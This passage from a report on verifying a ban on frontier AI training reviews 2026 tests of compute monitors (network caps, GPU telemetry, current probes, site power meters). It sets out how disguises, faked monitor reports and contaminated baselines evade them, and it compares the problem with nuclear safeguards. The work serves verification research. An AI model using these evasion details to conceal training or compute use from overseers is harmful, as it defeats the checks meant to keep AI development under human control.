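| 5.3 times | 6 days | 29 hours | 5 hours |

These times are for the whole example site, where the run takes 33 days at the start. At the middle rate, the covert run, which uses idle chips at night, would take four weeks after two years instead of eight months. Overt conversion would gain less, because the changeover would soon take longer than the training.

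Progress under a ban would probably be slower than this estimate, which comes from years when companies could test new methods at any scale. Some improvements help large models more than small ones, so researchers limited to small experiments might miss them. But a violator could still use the methods companies had already discovered, and would probably use the best of them from the first day.

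## Tests of methods for detecting a changeover

A firm that secretly diverts chips to training has to finish its model before anyone notices. Customers, staff and investors may notice late or not at all, so researchers have looked for physical signs of training that an inspector could measure. Between June and November 2026 they published tests of instruments at four points: the network between servers, the counters inside each chip, the cable that powers the chip, and the electricity supply of a whole site. None of the tests was done in a working data center, and the largest physical test used servers with eight GPUs.

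### Traffic between servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea of capping the bandwidth between groups of chips. They connected two servers with two A100 GPUs each, and a small program on each server reported that server's traffic every 15 seconds. When they trained small language models across both servers, traffic between the servers averaged 1 to 3 gigabytes a second. Serving text used about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to training, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second. They therefore set one alert at 1 megabyte a second and another at 2 gigabytes an hour.

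They then tried to avoid the alerts with DiLoCo, exchanging updates only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which triggered the alert. Spreading the data out evenly wouldn't have helped. At 2 gigabytes a second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes imply about 83 minutes of training, and 100 gigabytes spread over that time averages 20 megabytes a second. Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit numbers would reduce this to about 5 megabytes a second, which is still above the alert threshold.

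An inspector could also enforce the limit as a hard cap. At 1 megabyte a second, the ordinary run's data would take nearly four months to send. The 4-bit low-communication version would need only about seven hours, so a violator training a model this small could accept the delay. The cap would slow the training of larger models much more. A rack that trains DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model and exchanges 4-bit updates every 100 steps has to send 336 gigabytes after every 17 minutes of training. With a cap of 2 megabytes a second, a little more than Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate a rack needs to serve this model, each exchange would take nearly two days.

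The experiments probably understate how much bandwidth a modern service needs, because they left out the transfer of caches from the GPUs that process prompts to the GPUs that generate answers. At the earlier figure of 5 to 8 gigabits a second for each prompt GPU, this traffic is hundreds of times the cap, so an inspector would have to put both pools of GPUs inside one capped group. A group the size of the DeepSeek serving unit described earlier, with 352 GPUs running at 35% utilization, could reach 10²³ FLOP in nine or ten days and 10²⁴ in about three months without sending any gradients across the boundary.

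Loading a new model also exceeds the limit, so an inspector would have to allow occasional bursts or check the weights on a trusted server before they enter the group. The monitor is the weakest part of the test because it ran on the operator's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily fake its reports.

### Readings from inside the chip

Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, taken once a second, to tell training from other work. They recorded 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. One of their tables lists only 16 others. The recordings cover nine GPU models and about 117 GPU-hours.

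The software cuts each recording into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and computes 166 statistics for each one, such as how much the power varies and how regularly it repeats. A random forest then classifies each window as training or not by combining the votes of 400 decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly, catching 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others.

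Detection has to rely on patterns over time because other workloads can look like training in a single snapshot. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training configurations did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does.

A violator would try to disguise training as a service for customers, so the researchers also ran five rounds of attack and defense. In each round they designed disguises to fool the current classifier, then retrained it on the results. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family of disguises out of the training data. Average accuracy on unseen disguises was 95.2%, excluding those designed by attackers who had studied the classifier's internals. Against those attackers, accuracy fell to 87% on one family and 43% on another. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was easier to catch, at 99.6% or more.

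These results give some reason to think that large training runs are harder to hide than small ones, but every test ran on a single server. The inference recordings also did not include a service with many simultaneous users, which is what the operator of a converted fleet would imitate.

The method fails if the operator can alter the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume chips that protect and sign their own counters, and software that the operator can't replace. They also found that measuring power at the wall socket can expose some disguises that don't show up in the GPU's counters. On a desktop computer, several disguises kept the CPU busy and so added 180 to 230 watts of draw outside the GPU, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary work.

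### Current in the power cable

An inspector can bypass the operator's software by measuring the current a chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the optimizer updated the weights, because memory speed limits that step.

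Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current about ten million times a second. At two bytes per sample, monitoring 100,000 chips at that rate would produce 2 terabytes of data a second. But accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, which would reduce the data to 8 gigabytes a second.

They also made 680 recordings of four disguises and tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip itself raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. In the four models for which they report slowdowns, the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a 33-day run would take between about six and a half weeks and three and a half months.

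All the inference in these recordings was prompt processing. Token generation, which takes up much of a real service's time, did not appear.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, checked for declared work instead of forbidden work. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspector records the current while the chip does it, and the monitor later raises an alarm whenever the current differs from those recordings. The inspector doesn't need examples of forbidden work to build the monitor.

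Kimpson tested a monitor on one H200 with a model of only 168 million weights. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted five seconds to four minutes, and the median detection delay was three seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It raised none during the 28 minutes of token generation, but a result from so short a period is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to six an hour.

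An operator could also cheat by tampering with the recordings of declared work. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises an alarm whenever the chip does it, so the mistake is obvious. Recordings contaminated with training are more dangerous because the fault can go unnoticed. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so much that the monitor missed every window of one hidden run. The monitor also raised no alarms during permitted work, so nothing revealed the fault. An inspector would have to watch the recording being made and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles what an operator might hide.

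Kimpson also tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One caught every run in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged all the permitted prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt processing but completely missed one of the hidden runs. Both studies used the same type of GPU, so the 97% accuracy in the earlier study may not carry over to other workloads, even on the same hardware.

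### Following a rhythm at the site's meter

Fitting and guarding a probe on every chip would be a large project. Kimpson and colleagues examined whether one meter on a site's electricity supply could be enough to detect a changeover. In their model, a training run's power draw pulses with every step, about once a second, while inference has no steady rhythm.

The training rhythm wanders as heat, slow chips and busy links change the length of each step. A test for one fixed frequency quickly loses it. In simulations, such a test caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm and only 23% when the rhythm drifted by about 0.4 hertz. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

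1. Take five minutes of meter readings and cut them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, calculate how strongly the power varies in each of 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
3. Pick one band per frame so that the chosen bands are strong and the path through them changes slowly.

The score of the best path is

$$V = \frac{1}{36}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_{36}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{36} L_j(k_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{36}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

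Here $k_j$ is the band chosen in frame $j$, and $L_j(k_j)$ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that band's strength to the median strength in the frame. Moving by one band subtracts one point. Suppose the rhythm is always 7.4 times as strong as the median, which adds two points per frame. If it shifts by one band, a path that follows it loses one point once, while a path that stays in the old band loses two points in every later frame. The best path therefore follows the rhythm. Noise also produces strong bands, but they jump around, and the penalties for following them keep the score low. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying every combination.

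The tracker caught at least 96% of undisguised training windows with a threshold that gives false alarms in 1% of innocent windows. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Many billing meters report only every few minutes, which is too slow for this method.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways to disguise a run. Most had little effect on the tracker. The most effective, which makes the training schedule irregular, hid up to 73% of five-minute windows. In an experiment with a 30-million-weight model, a run disguised this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, though the increase could be different for a frontier model.

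All the power traces in this study are simulated. The simulation of training uses published measurements collected by Ko and Zhu, but Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of inference themselves and haven't compared it with a real service. This affects false alarms most, because a pool of servers that only processes prompts, or a large overnight batch job, might also draw power in a regular cycle. When the researchers simulated five loads that had a training-like cycle but produced no trained model, every detector they tried flagged at least 97% of the traces.

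Power smoothing could cause the opposite error by hiding training. Partly filling the gaps between pulses didn't hide it from the tracker, but enough energy storage could flatten the load completely. Operators may install this storage to protect the grid, so its presence wouldn't prove an attempt to cheat. An inspector could place a meter between the storage and the chips, but this is harder when the storage is inside each rack.

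### A year of false alarms

A year contains 105,120 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,050 false alarms a year from one meter, or nearly three a day.

Suppose inspectors monitor 100 sites. At one of them, someone uses 100,000 H100-equivalents to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, without disguising the run. The run takes eight hours, or 96 windows, and the tracker flags about 92 of them. Over the same year, the 100 meters raise about 105,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real, so sending an inspector to check each one would be impractical.

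Pooling alarms over a day helps because real alarms come close together. If the windows are independent, a site doing no prohibited training has less than a 0.1% chance of ten or more alarms in a day. A training run that goes undetected in 73% of its windows still produces about 78 alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues use a pooling rule that doesn't require the inspector to choose a stopping time in advance. For each window they calculate $p$, the share of innocent reference windows that score at least as high, and they multiply together the values

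$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A window in the top 1% multiplies the running product by 5, while an average one, with $p = 0.5$, multiplies it by 0.7. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. The chance of a false alarm at an innocent site is at most 0.1%, however long monitoring continues. If inspectors restarted the calculation every day, 100 sites would produce at most about 37 false alarms a year.

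An obvious run can trigger this alarm in ten minutes, or two windows, if each window scores higher than all 5,000 reference windows. If each only reaches the top 1%, the alarm takes five windows, or 25 minutes. Against the strongest disguise, the rule detected 44% of simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The disguise hid the rhythms of the other 13% especially well, and for nearly all of those runs, watching longer with the same rule wouldn't have helped.

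Pooling removes random errors but not systematic ones. If a site runs the same rhythmic batch job every night, the evidence against it will keep growing even though nobody is training a model. Inspectors would have to learn each site's normal loads, and an operator who knew which rhythms they ignored could try to imitate one.

Results from the chip classifiers also need to be pooled across chips. If a fleet of 100,000 chips did only permitted work, a 3.1% error rate would leave about 3,100 of them wrongly flagged at any moment. An inspector could look for thousands of connected chips whose classifications change together, since a large training job needs them all at once. But one new customer workload might also cause thousands of chips to be flagged together.

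### Telling how large a run is

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows small training runs, so an inspector who finds training may also need to know the size of the run to prove a violation. Every operation uses energy, which suggests that a power meter could give an upper bound on the amount of computation.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why that limit is loose. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. If $C$ is the declared number of operations, the energy that could pay for hidden work gives the limit

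$$\text{hidden operations} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

$r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy that an operation of declared work could plausibly use. $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty in the energy used for cooling and other overhead, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. Suppose declared work could use anywhere from 1 to 1.4 units of energy per operation, hidden work uses 1, and overhead is known exactly. Hidden work could then equal up to 40% of the declared work without raising total energy use above the plausible maximum for the declared work alone. The chips' free time also limits hidden work, and the lower of the two limits applies.

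One study calculated from measurements on A100 GPUs that power readings alone can't rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. One schedule in the study hid at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks, including rerunning the declared work, the maximum that could stay hidden fell to 5.9%.

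Even the best energy accounting would leave a large site room to cheat. If the same 5.9% applied to 100,000 H100s, hidden work could reach 10²⁴ operations in two days and 10²⁶ in about six and a half months. The larger run would take eight months using only chips idle at night, by the earlier estimate, so the accounting might barely constrain such training.

### What the operator must not control, and what escapes

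The methods differ in which equipment an inspector has to protect from the operator, and in which kinds of training they can recognize.

| Method | What has to be trustworthy | Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Many small training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitor, as tested | The operator's software and its list of links | Probably missed | Missed if each run stays inside one group |
| Chip telemetry | The chip's counters, their transmission and the classifier | Probably missed | Visible if every chip reports |
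| Current classifier | The inspector's probe | Probably missed | Visible if every chip has a probe |
| Comparison with declared work | The probe and the recordings of declared work | Probably missed if the operator declares similar serving | Visible if every chip has a probe |
| Site power meter | The meter and its position in the supply | Probably missed | May disappear into the background |

The most serious gap is in detecting rollouts, and none of the five detection tests included a full reinforcement learning run. An inspector would have to look for the weight updates instead, which occupy 20,000 of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker detected undisguised training runs that made up as little as 20% of a site's load. But updates in reinforcement learning may wait for rollouts, so their timing could be less regular than in the simulated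 pre-training runs. Training that changes only a small part of a model is also hard to detect, and it was the most successful disguise in both classifier studies that tested it.

The power simulations treat four small training runs, each using 1.25% of the load, as normal background, but runs of this size can be large enough to matter. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 1.25% is 1,250 chips, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 27 days at 35% utilization. A violator might also combine several such groups through low-communication training. Chip-level instruments are better suited to finding small runs, but only if the inspector covers the whole fleet.

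None of these instruments can find an undeclared site. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat that as a separate task for whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These sources need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. The task could be large, since public records don't show where more than half of the world's AI compute is located.

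Baker and colleagues recommend using several independent methods, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. They expect violators to get around the technical methods until researchers develop and test them much further. Combinations of methods remain largely untested. For instance, a network cap and a site meter could both miss the same small run inside one group of chips.

### Whether the alarm comes before the model

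Detecting a large training run on a monitored site takes much less time than the run itself. The current monitor took a median of three seconds, and Rahman and Tajdari estimate that chip telemetry could raise an alert within 15 seconds. The network monitor could take several minutes with five-minute averages, or up to an hour if only the alert on total traffic caught the run. The site meter could detect an undisguised 33-day run within its first half hour.

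The next table compares the strongest disguise with the time the example site needs to reach each limit. The chances come from the simulated day-long traces and assume the run fills most of the site.

| Training run | Time to reach this FLOP total | Chance that the site meter raises the alarm first |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 48 minutes | Less than 44% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 hours | Between 75% and 87% |
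| 10²⁶ FLOP | 33 days | About 87% |

Disguising the training also slows it down. If the 93% penalty held at this scale, a disguised run would take 64 days instead of 33 to match the quality of an ordinary 10²⁶ FLOP run, and the detector would usually raise an alarm on the first day.

An alarm doesn't stop the run. Someone still has to check for an innocent cause and get access to the site, which depends on the inspection rights in the agreement. Inspectors would have weeks to do this during a 33-day run, but an eight-hour run could be over before they arrived, even if the alarm came within seconds.

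The changeover may give earlier warning, because the trial jobs that engineers run while ramping up are real training and could trigger the same instruments before the main run starts. A developer that had kept a research cluster ready could skip most of these trial jobs.

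## Civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants as a comparison

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors plan their visits around how quickly an operator could switch from one to the other. Supporters and critics of AI agreements both cite this record.

### Enrichment and separative work

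About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (form of the element) that fuels most reactors and uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier isotope. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons.

Most modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, tall tubes that spin a uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, so the operator can draw off enriched gas at one end and depleted gas at the other. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect many of them in a cascade. Each stage passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back, and the waste that leaves the cascade is called tails.

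The effort involved is called separative work. Wood, Glaser and Kemp give the formula in Physics Today (2008):

$$\Delta U = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

$P$, $W$ and $F$ are the masses of product, tails and feed, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in that material. The value function $V$ is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises toward either pure isotope. It is defined so that a centrifuge can do about the same amount of work in a year at any concentration, so a single number can describe a plant's capacity. If the masses are in kilograms, the result is in separative work units (SWU).

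A reactor that produces 1 gigawatt of electricity needs roughly 20 tonnes of 4.5% fuel a year. If the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, each kilogram of fuel takes 10.24 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 9.24 kilograms of tails. The work is

$$1 \times 2.78 + 9.24 \times 5.77 - 10.24 \times 4.87 \approx 6.2 \text{ SWU}$$

The table compares a year's fuel with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in weapons-grade form, the amount that inspectors count as one bomb's worth.

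| | Fuel for one reactor for a year | Material for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 20,000 kg at 4.5% | 27.8 kg at 90% |
| Natural uranium needed | 205 tonnes | 6.1 tonnes |
| Separative work | 125,000 SWU | 5,400 SWU |

A plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium for about 23 bombs a year. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) estimates about 27 using slightly different assumptions.

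### How far reactor fuel is toward a bomb

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. If none of those are lost, reaching 4% means removing about 825 of the 993 heavier atoms. Going from 4% to 20% means removing another 140, and going from 20% to 90% means removing only 27 more.

Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, calculates how much of the work each step takes in a plant that enriches natural uranium to 90% in four steps. Reaching 3.5% takes 68% of the work. The next table applies the same method to one bomb's worth of material.

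| Starting material | Work already done | Work left | Uranium needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | None | 4,700 SWU | 7.8 tonnes |
| 4% | 71% | 1,400 SWU | 760 kg |
| 20% | 91% | 430 SWU | 130 kg |
| 60% | 98% | 110 SWU | 42 kg |

The total is lower than the earlier 5,400 SWU because Glaser's plant leaves more uranium-235 in its tails, which reduces the separative work needed but uses more natural uranium.

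An operator with a stock of reactor fuel can start from the second row of the table, and may not need to change the pipes, because batch recycling feeds the plant's product back through the same cascades. Glaser simulated this for cascades of 164 early centrifuges. One pass took uranium enriched to 3.5% up to about 16%, and a second took it to 91%. The gas reached its new concentrations within about four days.

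Batch recycling uses 90 kilograms of 3.5% enriched uranium for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, compared with 32 if the operator connects the cascades in series. If the operator has plenty of 3.5% material, batch recycling produces slightly more per centrifuge than connected cascades, and about 2,000 of these centrifuges could make enough for a bomb every three months. If the operator starts from natural uranium, batch recycling produces less than half as much as connected cascades.

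Goldston and colleagues examined a large commercial plant with 80,000 more powerful centrifuges in eight units. In their scenario, the operator rearranges one unit so that nine of its cascades enrich uranium from 5% to 34% and the tenth takes it to 94%. The other seven units keep making 5% material. The plant could then produce enough 94% uranium for 12 bombs a month, or 17 if it started with ten days of stored output. These figures leave out the time needed to change the pipes, which would probably be much longer than the time needed to bring the gas to its new concentrations. Goldston and colleagues describe the scenarios as only a rough guide.

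### Plutonium and the Rokkasho plant

Reactors also turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium, which makes up about 1% of the spent fuel. A 1-gigawatt reactor discharges 20 tonnes of spent fuel each year, containing about 200 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors count 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so a year's spent fuel contains enough for 25. The fuel is too radioactive to handle directly, so a reprocessing plant cuts it up by remote control, then dissolves it in acid and chemically separates the plutonium from the waste.

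Japan has spent decades building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. It is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 1,000 bombs. Japan intends to mix the plutonium with uranium and burn it in reactors, but it has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

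Inspectors check this kind of plant as an accountant checks a warehouse:

$$\text{missing material} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

The result is never exactly zero, because plutonium collects in pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. An error of 1% of Rokkasho's planned yearly plutonium output would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

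An operator could take even more without much risk of detection. If 1% is the standard error of the yearly balance and inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have to set the alarm at about 1.65 standard errors. A real loss would have to be twice that size to have a 95% chance of setting it off. That would be 264 kilograms, enough for 33 bombs.

More frequent material balances help inspectors detect a sudden theft. If they calculated the balance monthly with the same percentage error, they would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 22 kilograms in one month. But an operator could take a few hundred grams at a time, and a badly calibrated instrument may be wrong in the same direction every month. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals that show tampering.

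Accounting for computation is weaker. Even in the most favorable power-accounting result described earlier, hidden work equal to 5.9% of a machine's capacity could go undetected.

### What inspectors mean by timely

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants. Its glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For uranium enriched to at least 20%, it is the amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

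"Conversion time" is how long it takes to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It starts after the material has been obtained, so it corresponds to only part of breakout time.

| Starting material | IAEA estimate of conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds, or unused fuel containing plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months |
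| Uranium below 20% | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates assume that the violator has already built the facilities, tested the process with dummy materials and made the bomb's other parts. They leave out transport and final assembly. The AI changeover times given earlier similarly assume that the software is ready, so an unprepared violator would take longer in either case.

Reprocessing moves plutonium from the third row to the second. A plant like Rokkasho therefore worries inspectors even if no plutonium is diverted, because its owner would hold material that is weeks rather than months from use in a weapon.

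The agency's traditional goals for timely detection follow roughly the same scale. Inspectors aim to discover a missing significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces these numbers to an advisory group, which proposed them in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements. A prepared state that starts with metal could finish its bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, before the inspectors' one-month deadline.

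The IAEA separates "abrupt" diversion, in which an operator takes a significant quantity at once, from "protracted" diversion, in which the operator builds it up from small amounts. Using a serving fleet's idle chips every night would resemble protracted diversion. But the smallest run that the draft AI agreement bans takes only eight hours at the example site, so a timeliness goal for detecting training would have to be set in hours.

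### Separating safe from dangerous activities in 1946

The first serious plan for controlling nuclear energy put little faith in inspection. The US State Department published it in March 1946. Advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, had written it for a committee led by Dean Acheson, the department's deputy head. The most influential adviser was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

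The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that peaceful and military programs share so many steps that inspectors could not reliably police plants in national hands. It proposed giving the dangerous activities to an international authority, which would own uranium mines and operate the plants that enriched uranium or produced plutonium. Countries and companies could do safer work under license, such as making medical isotopes and running small research reactors. A state that wanted a bomb would first have to seize an international plant, which everyone would notice.

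The advisers also classed some power reactors as safe, provided that the authority "denatured" the fuel by mixing in isotopes that made it hard to use in a bomb. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium but not for plutonium, so part of the 1946 boundary depended on a mistaken technical assumption. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to less than 20% as "indirect use" material because it needs more enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, but it counts the plutonium from power reactors as directly usable.

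The plan never took effect. The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Countries instead kept their own plants and accepted inspections, the arrangement the advisers had distrusted.

Allowing inference while banning training is a similar attempt to separate safe work from dangerous work. Ownership is harder to divide this way, because the same chip can do both. An international authority that took over every machine able to train models would also run most of the world's AI services. Inference-only chips would be the closest equivalent to denatured fuel, but most chips sold for inference can still train models.

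### India's test in 1974

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from its CIRUS research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s, the United States had supplied heavy water for it, and India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. India described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union were also studying nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas.

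The reactor needed no conversion. It had a heat output of 40 megawatts, and a reactor of this type makes roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt each day. Running 250 days a year, it would make about 10 kilograms annually, a little over one significant quantity. India separated the plutonium at its own reprocessing plant, and the agreement with Canada gave international inspectors no right to check either facility.

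The weakness was that the promise banned a purpose without defining which activities served it. An AI agreement would risk a similar dispute if it banned frontier training without specifying whether rollouts count as training.

In response, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate tighter export rules. Those rules could not undo the test's effect on Pakistan. According to Physics Today, the test spurred Pakistan's weapons program and led Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working in the Netherlands, to copy centrifuge designs for it. Khan later sold parts and drawings to Iran and Libya.

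### Iran and the year of warning

Iran built its enrichment program in secret for more than 15 years before opponents of the government revealed it in 2002. Iran said the program was peaceful. In July 2015, after years of sanctions and talks, it accepted limits in an agreement with six world powers and the European Union.

| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching uranium |
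| Stock of low-enriched uranium gas or equivalent | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg |
| Highest enrichment | Nearly 20% | 3.67% |
| US estimate of breakout time | 2 to 3 months | At least a year |

Breakout time here means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, excluding the time to build it. The limits applied for 10 to 15 years.

The change follows from the separative work, measured in SWU, needed to enrich uranium for a bomb. Before the agreement, Iran was running about 10,000 basic centrifuges, each doing about 0.9 SWU a year. With plenty of 3.5% uranium, producing enough for one bomb takes about 1,500 SWU, or two months of their work. The 300 kilograms of gas allowed under the agreement contained about 200 kilograms of uranium, less than a quarter of what a bomb needs, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. That would have required about 3,900 SWU, or ten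 months for 5,060 machines, plus time for reconfiguration.

Neither limit would have been enough alone. Iran would have needed only about four months with the smaller plant and the old stock, and about five with the old plant and the new stock.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. In 2021 it began enriching to 60%. Inspectors estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium at that level just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That is enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. Even the 5,060 basic centrifuges that the 2015 agreement allowed could finish enriching the uranium for one bomb in about nine days.

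The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, but Iran restricted inspections, and by the end of 2025 inspectors had not been able to verify where the stock of 60% uranium was or how much remained usable. A hidden centrifuge plant a tiny fraction of the size of Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, could finish enriching that uranium to weapons grade within a year.

### Where the two problems are alike

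An enrichment plant and a data center can both switch to forbidden work with the machines they already have. In both cases, earlier legitimate work also gives a violator a head start.

If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training and 10²⁵ of post-training, a developer that already has the base model has done 91% of the computation, the same share of the enrichment work already done for uranium at 20%. Its breakout time falls by less than 91%, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Limits on chips alone would still leave out existing base models, just as limits on centrifuges alone would have left out Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium.

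The ways of reconfiguring an enrichment plant also have counterparts in AI. Batch recycling resembles training over a serving network because it starts quickly but wastes resources. Connecting cascades in series is more like installing a training network because it delays the start but makes better use of the machines. The faster, more wasteful method appeals most to an operator with a large stock of enriched uranium or, in AI, a large fleet of chips.

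Conversion times are also similar. Glaser's cascades settle within four days for batch recycling, and a developer with a mixed fleet needs 2 to 17 days to change over. However, cutting into a cascade's pipes releases small amounts of uranium hexafluoride gas, which reacts with moist air to form hydrogen fluoride, and Goldston and colleagues propose sensors to detect it. Switching the software on a cluster leaves no such chemical trace.

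Inspectors of both kinds of plant must also deal with innocent explanations. For example, an operator could say a unit is down for maintenance while workers change its pipes. Visiting the plant each time would be expensive for both sides, so Goldston and colleagues want automatic instruments with extremely low false-alarm rates. The detection tests for training had the same problem.

### Where they differ

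Uranium's most useful property for an inspector is that its enrichment can be measured. A monitor on a pipe can measure the concentration of uranium-235 in the gas to within a few percent, and highly enriched uranium in a plant licensed to enrich only to 5% is a violation in itself. Chips have no equivalent measurement. The instruments tested in 2026 infer training from side effects such as network traffic and power draw, but other workloads can produce similar effects.

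Uranium also leaves traces. Inspectors at Natanz found particles of highly enriched uranium that pointed to foreign equipment, according to Physics Today. A chip keeps no physical record of its past calculations unless it was designed to.

Enriched uranium is also easier to remove than a trained model. A bomb uses up its uranium, and an operator that ships its stock abroad no longer has it. An operator that copies a model keeps the original, and the copying can take less than a minute over a fast link. A treaty could remove 97% of a country's enriched uranium, as the 2015 agreement did, but nobody could be sure of having removed that share of a model's copies. Chips are more like centrifuges, because inspectors can count them and a violator cannot copy them.

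The amount of material needed for a bomb is also fairly stable. The significant quantities proposed in 1977 are still in use, while the computation needed for a given AI ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If bomb design had improved at that rate, a bomb that needed 25 kilograms of uranium-235 would need less than one kilogram after three years. The physics of a chain reaction rules that out, but no known law sets a similar minimum for the computation needed in training.

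A violation could require only a tiny share of either civilian industry's capacity. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives world enrichment capacity as 61.5 million SWU a year in 2022. The table compares this with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025, at 35% utilization.

| Forbidden product | Work needed | Share of a year's world capacity |
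|---|---|---|
| Uranium for one bomb | 5,000 SWU | 0.008% |
| Model at the draft agreement's threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.0006% |
| Larger model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.06% |

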